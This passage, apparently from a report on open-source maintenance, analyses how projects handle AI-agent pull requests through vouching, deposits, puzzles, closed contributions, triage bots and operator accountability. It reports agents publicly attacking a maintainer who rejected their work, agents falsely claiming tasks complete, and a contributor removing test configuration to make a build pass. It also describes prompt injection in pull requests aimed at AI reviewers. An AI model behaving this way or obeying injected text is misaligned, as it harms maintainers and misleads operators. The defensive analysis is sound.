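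Vouch avoids this problem more simply within one project. Only collaborators with write access can vouch for people, so a fake account that gets in cannot admit others. But projects can also import each other's lists, which lets a maintainer of any participating project admit an account to all of them. If an account applies to 20 such projects and each has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting it, the chance that at least one does is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Wrongful denunciations can spread in the same way, so a beginner who annoys one maintainer could be locked out of 20 projects.

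Hashimoto's system also runs outside GitHub. This matters to Ghostty, which announced in April that it would leave the site (Hashimoto, 2026, *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub*). A project that moves can keep its vouch list but loses GitHub's cap.

Vouching should not change how carefully maintainers check code. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that limits on outsiders reduce the volume of submissions but do not solve the problem of trust. The attackers behind the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through software packages, published malicious releases from accounts that other developers already trusted. A vouched stranger has far less power than those accounts had, but a reviewer may still treat the vouch as evidence about the code and check it less carefully.

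### The newcomer who knows nobody

Vouching is hardest on capable newcomers who have no contacts in the project. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers rated ten signs that a newcomer's AI-assisted pull request was worth reviewing. The strongest signs came from the pull request itself, such as a focused change, evidence of testing and responses to failed automated checks. Reviewers relied less on reputation or promises of future work. A newcomer can't show these strongest signs if the project closes the pull request automatically.

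Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, argue that vouching is likely to create a lasting bias, because people tend to form ties with others like themselves. Maintainers who choose who may contribute may keep choosing similar people, and future maintainers come from that group. Robles and German have not measured this effect at Ghostty. Maintainers who review open submissions can be biased too, but they at least have a stranger's code to judge as well.

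A project can lower this barrier by basing the vouch on work that takes little time to check. The calendar library might ask a newcomer to reproduce a reported bug and describe what they saw. The newcomer would need no contacts or reputation, and a maintainer could check the work in a few minutes. A good agent could pass, so the test would mainly exclude people and agents that won't do any preliminary work.

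### Refundable deposits

Another way to limit submissions is to charge for them. *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004) proposed "attention bonds" for email, in which a sender would put up a small sum that the recipient could keep if the message wasted their time. A software project could ask for a deposit with each pull request and return it unless maintainers judged the work careless.

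If projects require a $10 deposit for each patch, an operator who sends 500 patches and forfeits 80% of the deposits loses $4,000. A careful contributor who sends three, with a 5% chance of losing each deposit, loses $1.50 on average. The operator can't reduce the loss by using many accounts, or by spreading the patches over many projects if all of them charge.

A $10 deposit means little to a company testing its agent and a great deal to a student in a poor country, who may also have no way to pay online. Maintainers would have to handle the money and settle complaints about deposits they had kept. Someone who expects a merged patch to help them get a job might gladly risk $10. Paying could also make people feel entitled to a review. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a similar effect in an experiment at Israeli day-care centres. When the centres began fining parents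 who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the extra time as something they had paid for.

A deposit would suit security reports better than it would suit first patches, because each report takes experts' time and a project could waive the deposit for researchers with a record of valid findings. It would still discourage an ordinary user who found a real vulnerability by chance and expected nothing in return.

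### Computational puzzles

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that instead of charging senders money, an email system could require their computers to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each email. The puzzle would depend on the message and the recipient, so the sender could not reuse a solution. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer would have to solve a puzzle for every address.

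Adam Back's Hashcash, from 1997, put a similar idea into practice. The sender's computer appends a number to a short text that includes the recipient's address, then runs the result through a hash function, which turns it into an unpredictable string of bits. The computer tries different numbers until the string begins with enough zeros. If the recipient requires 20 zeros, the search takes about a million attempts on average (2 to the power of 20), but the recipient can check the answer by running the hash function once.

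Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued against these schemes in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). They calculated how hard a puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to hold back spammers who had taken over other people's computers and paid nothing for the processing. The two answers were similar, but using records from a large internet provider, they found that puzzles this hard would have stopped a significant number of legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of email.

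That objection is weaker for pull requests. Few people send dozens a day, and a project could exempt regular contributors. In *Proof of Work Can Work*, Liu and Camp (2006) similarly proposed easier puzzles for email senders with a good record. An agent's operator also usually pays for computation instead of stealing it, so a puzzle would at least raise the operator's own costs.

However, puzzles work by requiring a lot of computing time from anyone who sends enormous volumes, and agents can overwhelm a project with much less. A ten-second puzzle would occupy one processor core for 116 days if a spammer sent a million emails, but for only 83 minutes if an agent submitted 500 pull requests.

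A puzzle would also add little to what operators already spend. Suppose an agent uses $1 worth of a language model to write a patch, and an hour on a rented processor core costs 5 cents. A ten-second puzzle then adds about a hundredth of a cent. To double the operator's cost, the puzzle would have to take 20 core-hours, and an honest contributor with an eight-core laptop would have to leave it running for two and a half hours. An operator with a fixed budget might then send half as many patches, but could send more by renting hardware that solves such puzzles faster than a laptop can.

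Laurie and Clayton's conclusion therefore probably holds for agents, but for a different reason. A puzzle hard enough to stop operators who can already afford a model would also annoy everybody else. It also wouldn't restore the old filter, because a puzzle takes the same computation whether or not the sender has read any of the code.

### Why curl stopped paying for reports

A project can stop paying people for submissions instead of charging them to submit. From April 2019, curl paid researchers who reported security vulnerabilities. According to Chiang, the programme confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, an average of over $1,100 each. Daniel Stenberg announced on 26 January 2026 that the programme would end, and it closed five days later.

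More than 15% of reports once described real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. The team then had to read at least 20 reports to find one vulnerability, up from about seven. Stenberg blamed AI slop, but noted that reports that weren't obviously slop had also become worse.

A bounty makes invented reports worth sending even when they almost always fail. A report with a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning the average reward would still bring in more than a dollar on average, and a model could write it for a few cents. Stenberg wanted to remove this incentive.

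The reports improved afterwards. By April, Stenberg was calling AI-assisted ones "really good", according to Pipeline Mag, which publishes AI-generated articles and took the remark from Help Net Security. By October, his main difficulty was the number of accurate reports. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were guessing. But AI models also became much better at finding vulnerabilities during those months, which alone could explain the improvement. Other maintainers were also receiving many accurate reports.

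The continuing volume suggests that many people report vulnerabilities without being paid. One reason is public credit, since a confirmed vulnerability usually gets an entry in the CVE catalogue, which can name the person who found it. Neil suspects that some people send AI-generated reports to collect these credits, and the project now sometimes declines to issue CVE notices for minor flaws. This makes trivial reports less rewarding, but users may not hear about a flaw that matters in their set-up.

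Maintainers have less control over the rewards for ordinary patches. They can refuse to merge a spelling correction, as Neil did, but GitHub's activity graph can count a pull request as soon as someone opens it. GitHub could leave out rejected work, which would remove some of the reward for sending patches in bulk but also hide the efforts of beginners whose first attempts failed. The change would hardly affect an operator who isn't looking for a job, such as the one behind the matplotlib agent.

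curl did not restrict pull requests when it ended the bounty. Its maintainers spend no time on one until it passes all 200 of the project's automated test jobs, according to Chiang. Nobody can test a vulnerability report that way before an expert has read it, which helps explain why Stenberg restricted one channel and left the other alone.

### Closing pull requests altogether

A project can also stop taking code from strangers. Since February 2026, GitHub has let maintainers turn pull requests off or restrict them to collaborators (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). Turning them off also hides existing pull requests. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that some projects, including tldraw, a library for building drawing tools, refuse outside pull requests and use their own agents instead.

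Robles and German call a project like this a "stewardship community". A small core controls the code, and everyone else contributes by describing what is wrong or missing. They and MacManus describe several versions:

| Project | Code from outsiders | What outsiders can still offer |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | By invitation only | Reports, analysis and context |
| Ladybird, a web browser | Not accepted | Reports, testing and technical discussion |
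| Swamp | Internal team only | Problems and requirements |
| Symfony Language Tools | Pull requests turned off | Issues |
| Flue, a framework for agents | Closed and turned into issues or discussions | Bug reports, proposed fixes and feature requests |

These maintainers don't object to AI-generated code. Once they understand a problem, they can often direct an agent to fix it in less time than they would need to review a stranger's fix. In the review-cost model, an accepted patch saves maintainers at most the time they would have spent making the change themselves. If they can produce and check their own fix in 15 minutes, a stranger's patch that takes 30 minutes to review isn't worth reading, even if they are certain to accept it. The stranger's bug report is still valuable, because the maintainers might never have learned of the bug without it.

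Maintainers also know from experience how their own agents behave, but they have no such experience with a stranger's agent. Lars Grammel, an engineer at the software company Vercel, said in a video that MacManus quotes that a team can "develop trust in that particular agent configuration" after seeing it fix one type of bug many times.

Programmers download Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, more than 20 million times a week. By late June 2026 the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. Vercel then set up agents that reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them before a person decides whether to merge. Four weeks later, the company reported that these agents wrote 25–35% of the pull requests it merged and closed 70–80% of issues.

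The figures show that a team can quickly hand over much of its routine work, but not that the project could do without other contributors, since 65–75% of merged pull requests still came from elsewhere. An issue can also be closed because it is a duplicate or out of date, so 70–80% is not the share of problems the agents fixed. Vercel has a commercial interest in agents and published results from only the first month.

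Astro, a framework for building websites, uses agents in a similar way and has the person who reported a bug test the proposed fix before a maintainer looks at it. Its creator, Fred Schott, told MacManus that for five years issues had arrived faster than the team could handle them, and that this changed within six months. Asking the person who reported the bug to test the fix moves some of the checking to whoever knows the problem best. But an unattended agent that files a bug report could falsely claim to have tested the fix, so the maintainer may still need to repeat the test.

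Maintainers who stop accepting pull requests and use agents instead have to pay for those agents. A company can treat this as an ordinary expense, but volunteers would have to use their own money or donations. When outsiders send patches, they pay for the computation, though maintainers then have to spend time on the patches.

If a project closes pull requests, an operator may have an agent file bug reports instead, and these may be harder to check. GitHub has let projects restrict issues to collaborators since 29 June. Chiang worries about this option most, because issues are the main way for people who don't write code to report problems. A project that restricted both pull requests and issues would lose the reports its own agents need.

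### Losing the route to becoming a maintainer

The main objection to closed projects is that nobody can join them by doing the work. A closed project has to pick people before they have shown what they can do in its code. Robles and German argue that its agents can hide the problem, because work continues at full speed while only a few people, or even one, understand the project. If that person leaves, there may be nobody ready to take over.

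Users also lose a way to get changes that the maintainers don't consider important. A blind programmer who needs better screen reader support could once write it and ask the project to merge it. In a project closed to outside contributions, they can only describe the need and hope that a maintainer gives it to an agent. They may still maintain their own copy of the code, but they would have to update it for every new release.

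Casual contributors write so little of the code in popular projects that closing pull requests could shut out half of a project's contributors without noticeably slowing its development at first. Most of those shut out would never have become maintainers, but a project needs only one or two successors every few years, so losing even a few potential maintainers could leave it without one.

These consequences are still predictions, because the projects closed their pull requests too recently for anyone to know whether they will run short of maintainers. Many open projects also depend on one or two people, so staying open doesn't guarantee a successor.

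Robles and German want closed projects to train successors deliberately, but they don't recommend reopening pull requests to everyone, since that would bring back the work of reviewing them. Flue's maintainers already look for people to bring into the project among those who submitted its converted pull requests. The calendar library could do the same by inviting one person a month who had written a careful bug report to fix the bug themselves. At two hours of mentoring each, this would take 24 hours a year. If one in 12 of those people stayed and gave the project an hour a week, it would recover that time within six months.

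## Detecting and sorting unwanted submissions

Projects that still accept pull requests from strangers can use software to sort them before a maintainer reads them. Wikipedia's editors have used software to catch bad edits since 2006, and they combine several methods because no single method catches everything.

### How Wikipedia filters edits

An edit filter is a rule that checks a change when someone tries to save it. It looks for a pattern of text, such as a common insult, and can also use details like the account's age. Depending on the rule, the software records the edit, warns the person or refuses to save the change. Filters work well against vandals who repeat themselves, but they rarely stop someone who changes a birth year from 1912 to 1921, because that edit looks like a correction.

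Wikipedia's bots check edits after they appear. In 2006, vandals were adding references to the cartoon character Squidward across Wikipedia, and the administrator Tawker built a bot that recognised these edits by their wording. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) describes it as the first of a new type of bot. The bot's best-known successor, ClueBot NG, started in 2010 and uses machine learning. Its developers trained it on edits that people had classified as vandalism or legitimate. It scores each new edit and reverts those that score above a threshold.

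To set the threshold, the developers first decide what share of good edits the bot may wrongly revert. They then test it on edits that people have classified and find the score at which it wrongly reverts that share. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a developer gives the false-positive rate as 0.25%, or one good edit in 400. Editors generally thought this rate acceptable in exchange for removing more than half of all vandalism. A stricter limit would protect more good edits but let more vandalism through.

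By 2012, ClueBot NG was reverting more than 40,000 edits a month, typically within five seconds. Volunteers called patrollers look for what it misses. Many use Huggle, a program that queues suspicious edits and lets them approve or revert each one with one click. Other editors notice bad changes through their watchlists.

ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated these outages as natural experiments. Reverts took almost twice as long while the bot was down. A smaller share of edits was reverted at first, but people and other bots eventually dealt with the remaining vandalism. The outages were probably unrelated to the amount of vandalism, so they are fairly good evidence of what the bot contributes. Without it, readers see vandalism for longer and volunteers have more to clean up.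 A software project is less exposed when its filter fails, because a bad pull request only lengthens the review queue.

### Speedy deletion of unreviewed AI text

AI-generated articles rarely look like vandalism, so editors needed another way to deal with them. Deleting an article usually takes a week of discussion, far longer than a model takes to write one. In August 2025, English Wikipedia began letting administrators delete some AI-generated articles immediately. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that editors must be able to delete bogus content as quickly as people can generate it.

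Wikipedia's rapid deletion policy covers articles that still contain phrases a chatbot addressed to its user, or that cite false or invented sources, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. These signs suggest that nobody checked the text, since anyone who read it would have removed the chatbot's remarks. The rule therefore targets missing human review and doesn't require a general test for AI prose. Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing also lists stylistic features such as too much bold type, but treats them only as possible signs of deeper problems. It warns editors against just fixing these features, because that could make the AI text harder to detect.

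Articles without such obvious signs take longer to delete. If an article's only significant author has a history of using AI, Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal lets any editor propose the article for deletion. An uninvolved administrator can delete it if nobody objects within five days.

### Why AI authorship is a weak filter

A software project might want a program that estimates whether an agent wrote a submission and closes the ones it flags. Suppose such a detector catches 90% of agents' submissions and wrongly flags 5% of people's. The share of its flags that are wrong would still depend on what fraction of submissions come from agents.

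Let *a* be the share of submissions from agents, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of people's submissions that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are wrong is

*f* × (1 − *a*) ÷ [*f* × (1 − *a*) + *d* × *a*]

For 100 submissions, the average results are:

| Submissions from agents | Agents' work flagged | People's work flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
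|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 3 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 51.4% |

The detector is equally accurate in both rows. In the second, people outnumber agents so heavily that a small error rate among people produces as many false flags as correct ones. A tool that works well at a project with many agent submissions could therefore do harm at a project with few.

In the earlier example of the review-cost model, a review took 30 minutes, an accepted change saved 120 minutes, and maintainers accepted 40% of people's submissions and 10% of agents'. On average, the team therefore gained 18 minutes by reviewing a person's submission and lost 18 by reviewing an agent's. If the team would otherwise review everything, closing the flagged submissions unread saves 594 minutes when 40 submissions come from agents, but loses about five minutes when five do, not counting the loss of any newcomer who might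 have stayed.

Maintainers could make the detector more cautious about flagging submissions, as ClueBot NG's developers did. If agents sent five of every 100 submissions, and the detector caught half of those and wrongly flagged 0.25% of people's, about 9% of its flags would be wrong. The other half of the agents' submissions would still reach reviewers.

A project comparing detectors also needs to know what an advertised error rate measures. On Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers track their work, the team behind Automoderator, a newer anti-vandalism tool, estimated its false-positive rate at about 1%. For comparison, they proposed counting how many of an existing bot's reverts other users had undone. That count estimates the share of the bot's reverts that were wrong, which changes with the amount of vandalism. ClueBot NG's 0.25% is the share of good edits that it wrongly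 flags.

Detection errors may also affect the same people repeatedly. If errors are independent, someone with a 5% chance of a false flag on each patch has a 40% chance of at least one in ten patches (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Errors are probably correlated, though, because a person whose ordinary writing resembles a model's will keep writing that way.

Even correctly flagging a submission as AI-generated may not help, because most AI policies allow AI-assisted work that a person has checked, and maintainers can't tell from the text alone whether anyone checked it.

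### The reasons maintainers give

Maintainers who reject pull requests as slop often have better reasons than suspected AI use. Raskin and two colleagues read the comments on the flagged pull requests in their data and sorted the reasons into 24 types, from failed builds to personal opposition to AI. The table below regroups their counts by whether a machine could apply each reason fairly without knowing who wrote the pull request. Some pull requests had more than one reason.

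| Could a machine apply it fairly? | Reasons maintainers gave, with counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Usually | Breach of general contribution guidelines (88), no proof of testing (67), failed build (42), no reply from the author (20), issue already fixed (18), issue assigned to someone else or still under discussion (15), AI tool's signature (7) | 257 |
| If a person confirms it | Breach of AI policy (141), duplicate (76), unreasonable size (37), replaced by another pull request (12) | 266 |
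| No, because it takes knowledge of the project | Makes no sense (122), pointless (92), wrong fix (64), inconsistent (49), speculative (46), poor quality (36), misuse of the repository (13), trivial (5), possibly malicious (3) | 430 |
| No, because it depends on the author or on opinions about AI | "Looks AI to me" (117), author's profile (82), opposition to AI (9) | 208 |
| No reason to apply | Nothing stated | 439 |

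About 22% of the stated reasons (257 of 1,161) are in the first group. A build either succeeds or fails, whoever wrote the code, but the submission must not be able to change the test. Raskin describes a pull request whose author removed the configuration for a project's automated tests to make the build pass. The other checks in this group also need sensible settings. For example, a bot that closes pull requests after two days without a response would close those of people who went away for the weekend.

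The second group needs human review because the obvious rule would sometimes be wrong. Software can detect that two pull requests address the same issue, but the later one may contain the better fix. Maintainers sometimes used part of a flagged pull request even when they said another had replaced it. A size limit would catch some bad submissions, but the typical flagged pull request had the same number of commits and changed files as the typical one in the pre-AI study that Raskin uses for comparison.

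Some breaches of AI policy are easier to detect than others. Software can detect that a contributor left the disclosure box empty, but it cannot determine whether a person wrote the description. An AI tool's signature is easier to detect, but a project should reject a submission for containing one only if the project bans AI or the contributor denied using it.

The largest group of stated reasons for rejecting submissions requires knowledge of the project. For example, a maintainer may need to know that the team plans to delete that code next month to judge a change pointless. An AI reviewer with access to old discussions might find such a plan, but could easily miss one that the maintainers never wrote down.

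Judging submissions by the contributor's profile is quick, and it can be useful when a new account has just sent the same patch to 30 projects, but it also allows prejudice to influence decisions. Terrell and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that acceptance patterns differed depending on whether the contributor was an insider and whether their gender was identifiable. A system trained on past decisions could reproduce such differences, and a project might not notice because the system would apply them consistently.

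When maintainers gave no reason, there is no rule to automate. The stated reasons may also be incomplete. Raskin acknowledges that people explain their decisions afterwards and may choose a respectable reason over a hunch. A maintainer who thinks a patch looks AI-generated might look for a missing test and mention only that. A bot that enforced the testing rule would also reject patches whose missing tests the maintainer would have excused.

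### What triage bots check

Bots flagged or closed 119 of the pull requests in Raskin's data. Most of these bots were scripts that the projects ran through GitHub Actions, a service that starts a program when something happens in a repository. The most common reason, in 79 cases, was that the pull request broke the contribution guidelines, usually because its template was missing or incomplete.

A template is a form that appears in the description of a new pull request. The calendar library's template might ask which issue the change addresses, how the contributor tested it and whether they used AI. A script can check the answers within seconds and ask for anything missing. This saves a maintainer from writing the same request 50 times, but it favours agents, which can fill in every field, however many there are. Two-thirds of the flagged pull requests already linked to an issue, so a rule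 requiring a link would have stopped at most a third of them.

Proof of testing is harder to supply without doing some work. The Refined GitHub project, which makes a browser extension that improves GitHub's pages, automatically closes pull requests whose descriptions lack this proof. Its bot tells people who did test their change to add a screenshot or video. An agent that can operate a browser may be able to provide a real screenshot, which is useful evidence for the maintainer regardless of who produced it. But a script that only checks whether an image is present would accept any image.

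Hugging Face's transformers project also checks the contributor's account. The common reasons its bot lists for flagging a pull request include a new GitHub account and an unusually high number of forks within 24 hours. Raskin found 12 bot decisions based on contributors' profiles, all at this project. The number of forks is a better sign than account age, because few people prepare patches for dozens of projects in a day. Account age is also a weak sign for deciding exemptions from GitHub's cap.

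In another 54 cases, the only reason a bot gave was that the pull request looked AI-generated. These cases have all the problems of an AI detector, and contributors could not tell what to change. Electron, a framework for building desktop applications, at least invites people to resubmit if they think its bot made a mistake, which helps contributors who read the message and are still willing to try.

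The harm from an error depends on what the bot does to the pull requests it flags. A maintainer can later correct a wrong label, but a wrongly closed pull request stays closed unless somebody notices and objects. A project can reduce the harm by leaving the pull request open as a draft, naming the missing item, and waiting a week or two before closing the pull request. Maintainers can also check a random sample of rejected pull requests. If they check 20 a month and find that four were reasonable submissions, about a fifth of the bot's rejections may be wrong, though the sample is too small for an exact figure.

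### AI reviewers and manipulated text

An AI reviewer can assess things that a script cannot, such as whether a pull request's description matches its code. Two of the pull requests in Raskin's data involved CodeRabbit, a commercial AI review tool. At one project, it described a pull request as showing "several hallmarks of a low-value contribution". Such a judgement may well be right, but it is much harder to check than a report that the tests failed.

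Human reviewers look at more than whether the code works. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests, in which reviewers also often raised documentation, code style, testing and security. An AI reviewer could point out many of these problems before a maintainer spends time on them. But it can also flag code that is fine, or miss a fault because the explanation sounds convincing. Maintainers may not catch these errors if they defer to the tool, as some seemed to do at DataFusion.

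Another weakness of AI reviewers is that a contributor can put instructions in a pull request to influence the verdict. A language model receives the project's rules and the contributor's text together and cannot reliably distinguish which instructions to follow. A human reviewer might recognize the manipulation immediately or never notice it.

If a pull request contains commands meant to manipulate an AI reviewer, the damage depends on what the reviewer can do. If it only sorts the queue, the pull request moves up a few places and a maintainer still has to read it. If it can merge code or has access to the project's passwords, an attacker could get harmful changes released or steal credentials. Projects can limit the risk by withholding these powers from the model and by taking its rules from their own copy of the code, where the contributor can't edit them. Instructing the model to ignore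 commands in submissions may help, but a project shouldn't rely on it.

An operator can also influence the result without hiding anything. Commercial review tools are available to anyone, so the operator can run one on a patch before submitting it and have the agent revise the patch until the tool finds no problems. This may improve the code, as the project wants, but it makes the tool's approval less informative to maintainers, because any remaining problems are ones the tool can't detect.

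### What happened to Wikipedia's newcomers

The number of active Wikipedia editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007, then fell for years. Halfaker and colleagues investigated whether the site's defences against bad edits had contributed to the decline by driving away useful newcomers.

They first had to check whether newcomers had become worse. Two researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers judged the first-session edits of 100 randomly chosen newcomers from each half-year, without seeing the dates. The share of newcomers who were at least trying to help fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, but then stayed fairly steady. The quality of newcomers therefore doesn't explain why so many more of them left after 2006.

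The share of well-meaning newcomers who had at least one first-session edit reverted by other editors or bots rose from 6.1% in the first half of 2006 to 18.2% a year later. Over the same period, the share of these newcomers who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it did not recover.

The process had become impersonal, which may have been part of the problem. A newcomer whose edit is reverted is supposed to discuss it on the article's talk page. In 2010, editors who had reverted an edit by hand replied there about 56% of the time, but Huggle's users replied 7% of the time on average. Bots never replied, although 918 newcomers had tried to discuss a revert with one. Huggle also offered patrollers a choice between accepting and rejecting an edit, which gave them little encouragement to repair a clumsy but useful one.

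Newcomers whose edits were reverted with such tools were less likely to stay than those whose edits were reverted by hand. Among well-meaning newcomers, a tool's involvement cut the odds of staying by an estimated 90% or slightly less, on top of the effect of the revert itself. There is reasonable evidence of some effect, but few people in the sample were in this situation, so its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% to a 99% reduction.

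The study also can't establish how much of the decline rejection caused, because reverts weren't random. Well-meaning editors who were reverted had probably made worse edits or understood the site less than those who weren't, and might have left anyway. Wikipedia was also changing in other ways. Jimmy Wales had urged editors in 2006 to put quality before quantity, and the rules on writing about living people had become stricter. In the study's model, retention fell over the years even after controlling for rejection.

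A rough calculation suggests that first-session reverts directly explain only a small part of the fall in retention. The share of well-meaning newcomers who were reverted in their first session rose by 12.1 percentage points. If all of these additional people had left, and 25.6% of them would otherwise have stayed, retention would have dropped by about three points (12.1% × 25.6%), but it dropped by almost 14. Deleted articles, later reverts and unfriendly warnings could account for some of the rest. The share of reverts of well-meaning newcomers made with tools also grew from nothing in 2006 to 40% in 2010, so much of that growth probably came after the sharpest fall in retention.

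Better evidence comes from a controlled test of Reference Check, which prompts people adding new text to Wikipedia to cite a source before they publish. According to *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, people who saw the prompt completed 10% fewer edits than a control group. The completion rate fell by 13.5 percentage points on phones, from roughly 56% to 42%, but by only 2.3 points on desktop. Wikipedia may have been better off without some of the lost edits. Still, a request for one extra piece of information stopped many people on phones from finishing, and a pull request template may ask for five pieces of information.

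The wording of a rejection also matters. Researchers later tested different versions of Huggle's first warning and found that simple changes to the message could keep substantially more newcomers contributing. A project that uses a triage bot could start by rewriting the bot's message to say what is missing and how to reach a person.

### Whether software projects show the same signs

Some of the same signs have appeared in software. Afroz and colleagues found that projects merged a smaller share of one-time contributors' pull requests in 2025 than earlier trends predicted. Unlike Halfaker and colleagues, they did not rate the contributors' intentions or skill, so a surge in bad submissions could explain the result even if projects treated good ones the same as before.

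Rejection discouraged software contributors before AI tools were common. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues of people whose pull requests were not accepted. About 30% said the experience had demotivated them or put them off contributing again. Common reasons for rejection included duplicated work and a poor fit with the project's plans, both easy mistakes for a well-meaning newcomer to make. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study by Li and colleagues, which found that contributors abandon pull requests when nobody responds. A project without a filter can therefore also lose newcomers, if agents' submissions keep maintainers from replying to newcomers' pull requests.

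Automated rejection is still much less common in software than it became on Wikipedia. Bots closed 5.9% of the flagged pull requests in Raskin's data, or 10.2% excluding the two projects with the most flagged pull requests. Few authors protested when their work was flagged or closed, but this doesn't show that the decisions were fair, because a beginner who thinks a bot has misjudged them may leave and an unattended agent may not respond.

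Nobody seems to have tracked whether well-meaning newcomers return after a triage bot rejects their work. A large project could do this with little extra effort. When a newcomer's pull request failed the template check, the bot would randomly either close it or just label it. Reviewers who didn't know which pull requests had been closed would identify the newcomers who had made a serious attempt, and the project would count how many of them returned within six months. With 300 serious newcomers in each group, the test could reliably detect a fall in the return rate from 25% to 15%, but would probably miss a fall to 22%.

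## Holding operators responsible for their agents' conduct

Filters and caps keep some unwanted code away from maintainers, but they don't govern how an agent treats people who reject its work. Communities usually deal with bad behaviour through a code of conduct, which is meant to change what a person does next, but an agent's behaviour is harder to change this way.

### Warnings, apologies and bans

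Many open-source projects have adopted the Contributor Covenant as their code of conduct. Version 2.1 has four levels of sanction. Moderators begin with a private written warning and may ask for a public apology. For worse or repeated breaches, they can give a formal warning with conditions, a temporary ban or a permanent one.

People usually remember a warning, but an agent remembers one only if it saves the warning in its memory files. An operator can delete those files, and another agent run by the same operator may never have had them. Posting a warning takes a minute and might work, but maintainers can't rely on it.

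A model can write an apology in seconds, without the loss of pride or risk to reputation that a person faces when admitting fault in their own name. The matplotlib agent attacked nobody else after its apology, but this could have been because the operator told it to "act more professional", or it could have been chance.

A month's ban gives an angry person time to calm down, but an agent that runs on a schedule can resume where it stopped once the ban ends, or its operator can register another account.

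Manita and Amari scored six organisations' AI policies from 0 to 5 on enforcement. Only matplotlib got 5, because its policy covers unattended agents and provides for a ban and a report to GitHub. The others scored between 1 and 3. But the score measures what a policy provides for, not how well it works. The attack on Shambaugh came after he had enforced matplotlib's rule.

### Making the operator answer

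A project can require operators to answer complaints about their agents. Its code of conduct would treat anything an agent posts as if the operator had posted it. Wikipedia similarly requires bot operators to answer questions about their bots and repair any damage the bots cause.

Suppose a reviewer at the calendar library closes an agent's leap-day patch, and the agent accuses the reviewer of sabotage. The maintainers ask the operator to pause the agent, remove the accusation and explain what happened, all within three days. The operator can do all of this, and can also change the agent's instructions or take away its ability to post.

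The operator should have to stop the agent and repair the harm whether or not they intended it. The length of a ban can depend on what the operator knew and how they responded.

This rule works best with a careless operator who can be reached. The operator of the matplotlib agent said they had not read the attack before it went online. That would not excuse them under the rule, because they had chosen to let the agent publish without review. A project might let such an operator return if they agreed to approve every public post. One of Shambaugh's readers described software that would have held the attack as a draft until the operator approved it. Maintainers couldn't check that an operator was using such software, but they could ban the operator if the agent broke the rules again.

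An agent's reports may also mislead its operator. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, agents sometimes reported that they had completed a task when they had not. A complaint should therefore include links and saved copies, so the operator doesn't have to ask the agent what happened. An operator who was misled is less to blame, but only until they have seen the evidence.

Someone other than the operator may have given the agent its instructions. Manita and Amari cite a count by the security company SecurityScorecard of more than 41,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. An exposed installation has not necessarily been hijacked, but some operators could truthfully say that they did not cause their agent's behaviour. They would still be best placed to switch it off.

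Holding operators responsible largely fails when the operator is anonymous. A complaint on GitHub goes to an account that the agent may be monitoring, and the agent can answer in its operator's name. Maintainers can keep the account blocked until they are satisfied that a person has replied. This protects the project without identifying the operator, but it doesn't get the accusation removed.

### From closing a thread to reporting an account

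Maintainers can apply most sanctions within minutes, but these work only inside their own project.

| Sanction | Who can apply it on GitHub | Time needed | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request | Anyone with at least the triage role | Seconds | New pull requests and further comments |
| Lock the thread | Anyone with write access | Seconds | Other threads |
| Block the account | The organisation's owners or moderators | Minutes | New accounts and other projects |
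| Ban the operator | Whoever enforces the code of conduct | Usually days | An operator nobody can identify |
| Report to GitHub | Anyone | Depends on GitHub | Sites GitHub doesn't host |

Locking a thread also silences people with something useful to add, so it makes most sense once a crowd has arrived, as one did at matplotlib. If the crowd moves to other threads, the project can use GitHub's settings to temporarily restrict comments to people who have contributed before.

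A ban on an operator covers every account and agent they use, including future ones. It matters most to operators who want to stay in the community.

None of the first four sanctions can remove a post on another site. Blocking an agent may move the dispute to another site, as when TomWikiAssist kept complaining on its blog. The matplotlib agent's website ran on GitHub Pages, GitHub's free web hosting, so GitHub could have removed the post attacking Shambaugh. If the operator had rented a server from another company, Shambaugh would have had to find that company and persuade it to remove the post.

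### GitHub's rules on machine accounts

GitHub's terms of service have long required a human to create each account. They allow machine accounts, which exist only to perform automated tasks, if a person accepts the terms on the account's behalf, gives a valid email address and takes responsibility for the account's actions. Several people may direct the account, but its owner remains responsible. A person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal account.

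GitHub's terms already make the operator responsible, at least to GitHub. An agent that registers itself breaks them, as does an operator who opens dozens of free accounts to get around a project's cap. But the profile doesn't have to name the account's owner, and a valid email address may be one that only the agent reads. Maintainers can report a breach, but they can't see GitHub's records or make the company act.

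### Ways to find an operator

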